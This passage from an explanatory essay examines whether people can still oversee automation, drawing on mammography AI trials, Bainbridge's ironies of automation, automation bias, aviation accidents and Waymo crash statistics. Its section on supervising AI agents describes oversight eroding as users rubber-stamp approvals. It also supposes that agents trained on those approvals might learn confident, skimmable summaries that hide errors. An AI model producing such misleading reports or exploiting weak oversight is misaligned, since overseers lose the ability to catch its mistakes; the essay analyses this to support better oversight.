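### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest trial of such a division of work is MASAI, which tested AI on real patients in Sweden's breast screening programme. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 while two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, so the trial tested triage together with advice. At least one radiologist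 still read every examination.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard reading, and counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Radiologists seldom get this feedback, and collecting it took two years of follow-up.

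There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a ratio of 0.88. The data are compatible with ratios from 0.65 to 1.18, so Gommers and colleagues narrowly showed what they set out to show, that the AI group's rate would be no more than 20% higher. The trial doesn't establish that AI reduced the rate, because that range includes no difference and a modest increase. Headlines nevertheless presented the result as a 12% cut, and Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

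Radiologists with AI found more cancer. Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, with no increase in false alarms. Lund University reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Those figures work out to about 338 cancers found by screening in the AI group and 262 in the other, so screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers.

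Chance could account for part of the gap. Otherwise, most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening or later, or would never have caused trouble. Finding them early may well have helped many of the women, but we can't tell how many from the interval cancers.

The clearest gain was that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. AJMC, a health-care journal, quotes the lead author, Jessie Gommers, as saying that this could free them for other work and shorten waiting times. For most women, the software in effect replaced the second radiologist without making the screening measurably worse.

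MASAI had no group in which the software decided alone, so it can't show whether the remaining radiologist improved on the software's own decisions. It also can't show whether the extra cancers were found because the riskiest examinations went to two readers or because the software marked suspicious areas for radiologists to check.

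## Whether people can still step in after automation takes over

The expertise argument's third premise is that operators can still avert accidents once automation has taken over the routine work. The Hudson landing and the Swedish screening trial are poor tests of this premise, because the pilots and radiologists still did much of the work themselves. A better test is a case where an operator has mostly watched a machine for months or years and suddenly has to act.

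Stepping in may mean taking over from a machine that has failed, or noticing that a machine is wrong and overruling it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) consider noticing errors harder, presumably because the machine may give no sign of trouble. They also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

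### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, set out the classic case for doubting the premise in five pages. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Her reasoning goes like this:

1. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine.
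2. Physical skill fades without use. A practised operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions. Someone out of practice overshoots and corrects, and can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own handling.
3. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. They also learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which a classroom can't replace.
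4. The operator lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who must take over at once has no such time.
5. By then something has usually gone wrong, so the job calls for more skill than normal operation does.

Bainbridge saw a further irony in the monitoring. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. She calls this an impossible task, which seems a little strong, since even a passenger who couldn't fly an aircraft can see that it is heading for a mountain. Her point is more convincing when nobody can judge the machine's decision until much later.

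Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, experience that the next generation would not have. At one plant, operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. She took this as a sign of how much people value their skill, but it must also have given the operators useful practice at manual control.

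Operators' shortage of practice gets worse as machines become more reliable. Suppose an operator works 2,000 hours a year and has to step in once every 10,000 hours. The operator would face one failure every five years on average and, if failures occur at random, would have a 37% chance of facing none in that time. If engineers make the machine ten times more reliable, about 45% of operators will face no failures in a 40-year career. A company with 1,000 of these operators would still have about 20 failures a year, and in most cases the person on duty would never have faced one before. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

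When automation fails, the operator may not be paying attention, may trust the machine too much, or may no longer know what to do. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to look at the evidence for each separately.

### Lapses of attention

Bainbridge's claim about attention is based on experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth ran in the 1940s. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and had to report whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They noticed about 85% of the jumps in the first half-hour and fewer than 75% after that.

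Citing this work, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Mackworth's volunteers did better than that suggests, since they still noticed most of the jumps. But they had about two dozen jumps an hour to keep them alert, so the experiment can't show how well people watch for something that happens once every five years.

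Bainbridge recommends alarms, and "even alarms on alarms", for rare events that need a quick response. But somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails, and a panel full of flashing lights can confuse the operator. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to fail obviously rather than gradually. She doubts that making operators keep a log would help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

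The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had an operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and brake if the system failed. According to the NTSB, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about one second before the crash. The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force.

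So a person could have stepped in, but the job required hours of attention to a car that nearly always drove itself, and replacing a careless operator would not have made it less dull. Uber had also recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The board criticised the company for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency.

### Trusting the machine too much

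An alert operator can still miss a problem because the machine didn't report it, or follow the machine's advice when it is wrong. Both errors are forms of automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured them in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), an experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges during a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them that the gauges were completely reliable.

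Professionals make the same mistakes as students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 82% when the suggestion was correct to 45% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, it fell from about 80% to 20%.

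It's hard to train people out of this bias. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 review which concluded that experts are also susceptible and that neither training nor instructions had prevented it. The bias may partly be a reasonable way to save effort, since someone who checks 1,000 results from a machine that is right 99% of the time will find nothing wrong in 990 of them. But the person is there to catch the other ten.

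### Loss of skill

Pilots seem to retain the manual skills of flying better than the mental ones. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments properly, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments.

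Sixteen pilots is a small sample. Gan and Gan cite a larger study of 126 airline pilots, in which recent flying practice predicted how well pilots flew a manual landing approach better than total experience or time since flight school did. This suggests that pilots need regular practice to maintain their skill, though those who get more practice may differ in other ways.

The most direct medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. The clinics used the software on some days and not others, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from before and after its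 introduction.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The uncertainty range for that six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points. Detection fell at all four clinics, and the overall fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, so something other than the software may have changed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

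The size and speed of the fall also make lost skill a doubtful explanation. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study counted 734 examinations with AI, about 39 per doctor. It left out some others, but three months is still a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off, which would be a loss of effort more than of ability.

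Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Either their unaided performance had fallen by more than the software could make up, or the patients or working conditions had changed. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

Two later studies found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had detection software, while they used it and after they stopped. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

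| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was clearly better or worse after they stopped using it than before they started. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) compared 4,712 patients at a Japanese centre that had the software in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the other rooms did not decline over three years.

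The Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a fairly large loss. Within its margin of error, the experienced doctors' true rate could have fallen from 28% to about 23%, nearly as much as in Poland, or risen slightly. For now, the Polish result is a reason to keep testing doctors without their software, but it doesn't prove that the software damages their skill.

### Air France 447

The mechanisms are harder to separate in an accident than in a study. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, leaving two co-pilots to fly by hand at 35,000 feet at night while the captain rested. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. He needed to lower the nose to recover, but he mostly kept pulling it up.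 The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

This case fits Bainbridge's argument closely. The crew had to fly by hand with confusing instruments and little time to think. The captain came back after about a minute and a half and had to understand a situation he had not seen develop. By then the faulty airspeed readings had returned to normal, but the aircraft was still stalled.

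BEA found that the co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings, so it isn't quite right to say that they had lost the skill. The design of the aircraft's stall warning also misled them. The warning stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected the reading, and it could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to make things worse.

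Other Airbus crews had experienced the same failure and kept control. An advocate of automation could also reply that a computer might have held a safe nose angle and engine power until the readings returned. That would probably have been enough here, so the accident is a reason to automate more as well as to train pilots better.

### People who supervise AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that plans a task, acts, observes the result and repeats. A person may approve some of its actions or review the finished work. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) cite an international scientific assessment which found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail. They also warn that groups of agents could overwhelm human oversight faster than people can respond.

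In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to such agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to judge the agent's steps while pursuing their own goals. The agent produces plans, commands and text faster than anyone can read them, and after enough requests for approval, users stop looking closely at what they approve. In interviews the paper cites, experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

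They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may train an agent on people's approvals, treating them as evidence that it did well. If tired users tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could produce more such summaries, making errors even harder to spot.

The worry is reasonable, but Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and didn't measure the loop they describe. Much of the evidence they cite concerns people using AI for other tasks, such as writing essays, rather than people supervising agents for months. They answer the objection that users will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

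Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to work out how much checking skill an organisation would keep. In their example, staff review software changes with the help of an automated checker. Skill fades over time, and practice and training cost money. The organisation knows this, bears the full cost of missed errors and chooses the cheapest policy. The percentages are simulated, not measured:

| Automated checker | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails | Errors found ten periods later |
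|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| More informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In the model, human skill adds so little while the best automated checker is working that the organisation stops paying for routine practice. When the checker fails, the staff find only about a fifth of the errors. This happens without anyone being lazy or complacent, so careful management alone wouldn't solve the problem.

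The best checker is still the best choice on average. Over a long period that includes failures, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the worst. During failures alone, however, it misses 41.3% with the best and 23.0% with the worst. Whether it should pay to keep more skill depends on how much harm an error does during a failure. A company that fixes typing mistakes on a website can probably accept the risk, but a power plant might not be able to.

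Gan and Gan also show why a promise to retrain staff after a failure is not enough. The organisation must begin with

*skill needed at the start = minimum skill ÷ sᴸ⁻¹*

where *s* is the share of skill that survives each period and *L* is the number of periods before new training starts to help. If 90% survives and training takes four periods, the staff need 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37 times the minimum. With any less, they would fall below the minimum before the training helped.

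Neither paper measures how fast people who supervise agents lose their skill. Gan and Gan suggest testing reviewers without their usual tools, on cases that include planted errors, and counting false alarms so that a reviewer can't score well by rejecting everything. In their example, even a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would be too small to detect the skill lost in one period. Most organisations would have to test many people, or over a longer time, to learn whether their staff were becoming less able to step in.

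### Falling accident rates and regular practice

Defenders of automation can point out that flying became much safer as airliners became more automated. In Airbus's accident statistics, the most automated generation of jets has the lowest rate of fatal accidents. This is a good answer to the claim that automation has made flying more dangerous overall. But not all of the gain can be credited to automation, because engines, weather radar, training and air traffic control improved in the same decades, and two pilots stayed in the cockpit.

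Accidents can become rarer even as operators get worse at handling failures. Suppose operators face 200 failures a year and handle 90% of them, which leaves 20 accidents. Better automation cuts the failures to 20. Even if the operators are so out of practice that they handle only half, accidents fall to ten. With their old skill they would have had only two, so the loss of practice causes eight accidents a year.

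Practice can restore some of operators' ability to step in. Bainbridge proposed letting them control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if managers dismissed that idea. Gan and Gan describe American rules that require practice. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty.

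Rules that require people to do some of the work don't ensure that they practise what they would need to do in an emergency. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. In 2016 government auditors found that the agency lacked a good way to know how often pilots did so.

Simulators can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, and pilots in a simulator usually expect something to go wrong. Bainbridge recommended teaching operators general strategies for solving problems, since it makes little sense to train them to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. She thought practice would not help with failures that develop within seconds. Those needed a reliable automatic response, and if engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

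Airline pilots and reactor operators can practice regularly because they work in licensed professions and their employers pay for training. Regular practice would be much harder to arrange for everyone who owns a partly automated car. Mitchell and colleagues want companies to require people who supervise AI agents to do the underlying task without AI from time to time. This may well work, but companies buy agents to save the time that task takes, so the practice is likely to be among the first things they cut.

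### Letting the machine watch the person

Designers can also reverse the usual roles, so that the person does the work and the machine steps in when the person is about to make a dangerous mistake. This keeps the operator in practice and gives the machine the job of monitoring, which people find boring.

| System | What the person does | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope protection in airliners | Flies the aircraft | Stops the pilot from stalling it or exceeding other safe limits |
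| Automatic emergency braking | Drives the car | Brakes if a collision is imminent |
| Ground-collision avoidance in fighters | Flies the aircraft | Pulls it up just before it would hit the ground |
| Watch alarm on ships | Keeps a lookout | Calls for help if the watchkeeper doesn't respond |

Automatic braking has spread furthest. IIHS research from 2017 found that cars with a collision warning and automatic braking had about half as many rear-end crashes as similar cars without them. Drivers don't need any training to benefit. Later IIHS research found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but no clear benefit on unlit roads at night. Uber's test car had a Volvo system of this kind, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo's later simulations suggested that the braking system would have prevented Herzberg's death in most versions of the crash.

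The fighter system suits its task unusually well. Its computer compares the aircraft's path with a map of the ground and, only at the last moment, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up hard. In 2016 it saved an F-16 student pilot who had passed out in a tight turn. A fighter pilot almost never means to fly into the ground, so there is little doubt about when the system should intervene. An airliner can't pull up as sharply, so a similar system would have to act earlier, when the pilot might still have a good reason for flying low.

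Envelope protection, which keeps an aircraft within safe flight limits, helped the captain who landed on the Hudson, but on Air France 447 the loss of reliable airspeed data disabled both the autopilot and the stall protection. A safeguard that uses the same sensors as the system it backs up may fail with it, and one that acts on false data can cause an accident, as the 737 MAX software did. A system that can override a person therefore needs better evidence than one that only sounds an alarm.

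The ship's alarm is cheap and works on almost any vessel. If the watchkeeper doesn't press a button or show other signs of activity every few minutes, the alarm eventually wakes other crew members. It detects someone who has fallen asleep, but an officer busy with paperwork can press the button without looking out of the window. Bainbridge mentions a 1981 proposal to have a computer track operators' eye movements instead. Some cars now do this with a camera, but eye tracking shows only where a person is looking.

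Bainbridge advised designers to check the effects of a person's actions rather than the steps taken, because there may be several good ways to do the job. Designers can do this if they can define the danger in advance, as they can with a stall or a collision. A wrong diagnosis or a poor choice of airport is much harder to define in advance. Having a machine check a person's work also does little to reduce staffing, since somebody still has to fly the aircraft or drive the car.

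The same limits apply to work that companies now give AI agents. A programmer could write the code and let an AI check it, which would keep the programmer in practice but give up most of the speed that made the agent attractive. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which fixed rules limit what an agent may do without approval and automatic checks handle whatever doesn't need judgement. A simple rule can stop an agent from deleting a database, but somebody who understands the software still has to notice if the agent has designed one badly.

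## How driverless cars compare with human drivers so far

Once driverless cars have covered enough miles, researchers can compare their crash rate with that of human drivers instead of relying on the error argument or the expertise argument. The cars' crash rate already reflects every term in the accident formula, so researchers don't have to estimate separately how many accidents drivers avert. The main difficulty is choosing a fair human rate for the comparison.

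### Waymo's figures to June 2026

Waymo publishes its robotaxis' crashes and mileage alongside a human benchmark for the same places. By the end of June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, 89% of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. These are the rates per million miles, counting every crash regardless of fault:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
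|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The 95% reduction is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if chance is the only source of error. The figure for all injuries is more certain because it is based on about 182 crashes, compared with an expected 1,023.

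Results for single cities can mislead. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for both Atlanta and Los Angeles, where its cars had none. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two such crashes over the same distance, so a driver no better than average would have about a 15% chance of having none. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten, so luck is very unlikely to explain the result there.

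The gains also depend on the type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48%. They make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. A robotaxi can avoid hitting the car in front but can do little to stop a driver who isn't looking from hitting it from behind.

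### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police records of crashes in the counties where it operates and official estimates of how far people drive there. It counts only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and then makes two adjustments.

The first adjustment is for location. Dense parts of a city have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, and robotaxis go where their customers are. Waymo therefore gives more weight to the human crash rate in the areas where its own cars drive most.

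The second correction is for crashes that aren't reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the recorded human rate is divided by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without this correction, the benchmark for any injury would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, because it has no estimate of how many of those crashes go unreported.

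Waymo counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company records only its own cars' miles, so its rate should be compared with the human rate for crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing robotaxis with the first figure makes them look about 70% worse than they are.

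Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if someone alleges that the car contributed, because police records don't count untouched vehicles. This treats both sides alike, but it favours Waymo because the figures won't include a crash in which a driver swerves around a badly stopped robotaxi and hits somebody else.

### The insurance institute's count

For *Rise of the machines*, the Insurance Institute study that found 68% fewer crashes, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' reports to NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each incident. They did this instead of estimating how many crashes people fail to report. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, notes that data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Teoh and colleagues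 had to narrow 1,692 records, many of them duplicates, to 159 crashes that they thought someone would or might have reported. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles by the end of 2024.

That gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The uncertainty range for the reduction is 60 to 75%.

The result depends heavily on which incidents the researchers judged too minor to count. Before they removed those, driverless Waymo cars had 372 incidents, or about 7.4 per million miles, which would look much worse than the human rate. Of the 64 that remained, the researchers were sure of only 25, and counting those alone would put Waymo 88% below human drivers. But Waymo would be level with human drivers only if the researchers had wrongly rejected 139 reportable crashes, nearly half of the incidents they rejected. They were probably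 not that far wrong, since only 16% of the incidents they rejected, across all companies, showed any sign of police involvement.

In the study's two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes, Waymo cars hit the vehicle in front twice and were hit from behind 13 times. Their rate of hitting the vehicle in front was 91% below the human rate. Their rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower, but that difference could be due to chance. The cars also had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more per mile than human drivers, but three is too few to support a comparison.

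The two sets of figures differ most by city. Waymo's are for injury crashes to June 2026, while the institute's are for all reportable crashes to the end of 2024:

| City | Waymo's injury rate | Waymo's human benchmark | Difference | Difference found by Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
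| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +3% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | Not included |

The robotaxis' injury rate varies little between cities, but the human benchmark varies more than threefold, so San Francisco looks like Waymo's best city mainly because human drivers crash so often there. Waymo's San Francisco record would be a 66% reduction if it were compared with Phoenix's human drivers instead. The Austin result from Teoh and colleagues is based on only two crashes and can be ignored.

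The difference between the institute's and Waymo's figures for human drivers is harder to explain in San Francisco. The institute's rate for injury crashes there is 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's figure for human drivers is about 4.56, even without its correction for unreported crashes. In Phoenix and Los Angeles the two sources almost agree once that correction is removed, so the cause seems to be local. One possible cause is that Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although the robotaxis mostly drove in the denser city. Streetsblog USA's *Report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may also have contributed. That seems likely, because injury crashes are 53% of the human crashes recorded there and only 29% of those in Phoenix. Police around San Francisco probably record fewer minor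 crashes, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. In the institute's data, Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is 76% lower than the human rate, but that result is based on only five crashes.

The 35% figure is probably too low for San Francisco, and the 90% figure depends on a statistical model of where people crash. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo (2026) quotes in its previous update, thinks the consistency of the results across locations supports the conclusions. That consistency does support the claim that the cars crash less often, but it is weaker evidence for the size of the difference.

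The measured 68% is close to PAVE's forecast of 72% and about twice the institute's forecast, but both forecasts assumed that every vehicle drove itself. Waymo's cars still share the road with human drivers, and Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes. If they are right, automating the other vehicles might prevent many of the remaining crashes.

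### Crash types and empty cars

Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) therefore studied what kinds of crashes driverless vehicles have rather than how often they crash. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' written reports from 2021 to 2024 into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes.

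Whichever definition of a reportable crash Jang used, two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The share was less than half as large for crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, and about a fifth to a little over half as large for single-vehicle crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless vehicle hit another about once for every eight times another hit it, while the ratio for human drivers is one to one. This fits the institute's findings, but a low ratio can mean either that driverless cars seldom hit others or that others hit them unusually often.

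The preprint also gives a reason to be cautious about assigning blame from the reports, which the companies write themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle, but the language model, using only the written accounts, classified just seven that way. Jang therefore used the contact records for the rear-end ratio, whereas Teoh and colleagues relied on the written accounts to decide who had contributed most to each crash. Three careful readers may be harder to mislead than a language model, but the figure of 54 out of 64 could still make Waymo look better than it should.

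Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to be hurt, while a human-driven car always has a driver. About half of the driverless vehicles in the reported crashes were empty. In Jang's sample, somebody was hurt in 14% of crashes with an empty driverless vehicle, 44% of those with an occupied one, and 66% of those with a human driver. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in injuries between driverless and human crashes.

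Empty seats affect how many crashes cause injuries, but not how many crashes happen. As a rough test, if every robotaxi had carried somebody, Jang's figures suggest that injury crashes would have been about 1.56 times as common. That would raise Waymo's rate from 0.67 to about 1.04, still 72% below its human benchmark. Waymo also replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag crashes were down 82%, the same as its injury crashes. This is a good answer because it removes most of the effect of empty seats from the comparison.

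Having fewer people in cars reduces injuries, even if it has nothing to do with driving skill. Extra empty trips could cancel this benefit by adding traffic. Waymo responds that it would have to increase total driving by over 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, but the injury crash rates support a stronger claim. With 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, its cars could drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes rose.

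### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to measure them. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation paper that calculated that driverless cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability.

The lowest of these requirements applies to cars that never have a fatal crash. If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e⁻ʳⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so the distance needed to be 95% confident that the cars are no worse than people is

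*miles needed without a death = 3 ÷ human death rate*

This comes to roughly 250 million miles at the recent US average of about 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. RAND warned that the fleets operating at the time of its report would need tens or hundreds of years to drive such distances. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week and could cover that distance in a little over a year.

Waymo has passed that distance, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in one of the others. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck and killed him. Neither account suggests that the robotaxi drove badly, but the benchmark counts crashes regardless of fault. These crashes therefore count too,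 and the simple formula no longer applies.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for fatal crashes because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. It counts about three crashes involving serious injury or death through June 2026, so at most about three were fatal, unless a police report is still missing.

The national death rate is also the wrong benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads, which Waymo's comparison leaves out, and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved. The institute's data provide a better one. On ordinary roads in its four urban areas, 4,895 human drivers were involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's true number is two, a fleet no safer than human drivers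 would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, and if it is three, the chance of three or fewer is 15%.

So the record on deaths is encouraging but not conclusive. The estimate of six is also rough, because Waymo's miles have a different mix of cities and years. The absence of any fatal crash in the institute's own study is even weaker evidence, because human drivers would have had only about one in 50 million miles.

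Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because the simulations cover only fatal crashes that people caused, they can't show whether the software would cause deaths that people now avert.

### Average drivers, attentive drivers and the Santa Monica crash

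Waymo's benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out that the cars might compare less well with an attentive, sober driver. Teoh and colleagues accept this, and consider it equally legitimate to compare the cars with how people actually drive or with how well they could drive. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change the present situation, and that nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

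To match Waymo's injury rate, attentive drivers would need to have 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver. That seems unlikely, since inattentive drivers hit them too, but this is only an inference. Waymo says it has found no public data good enough to compare its cars with taxi or ride-hailing drivers, whom they most directly replace.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with human drivers of the latest models, they had 86% and 90% fewer, so having newer cars doesn't seem to explain the difference.

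Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the record of human drivers. His complaint is reasonable, but a person choosing between a robotaxi and driving home sober has good reason to care about the stricter comparison with sober drivers.

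A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows how hard it is to compare driverless cars with human drivers. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old who had run into the road near a school from behind a double-parked car. The child had minor injuries, and the NTSB opened an investigation. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and used a model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

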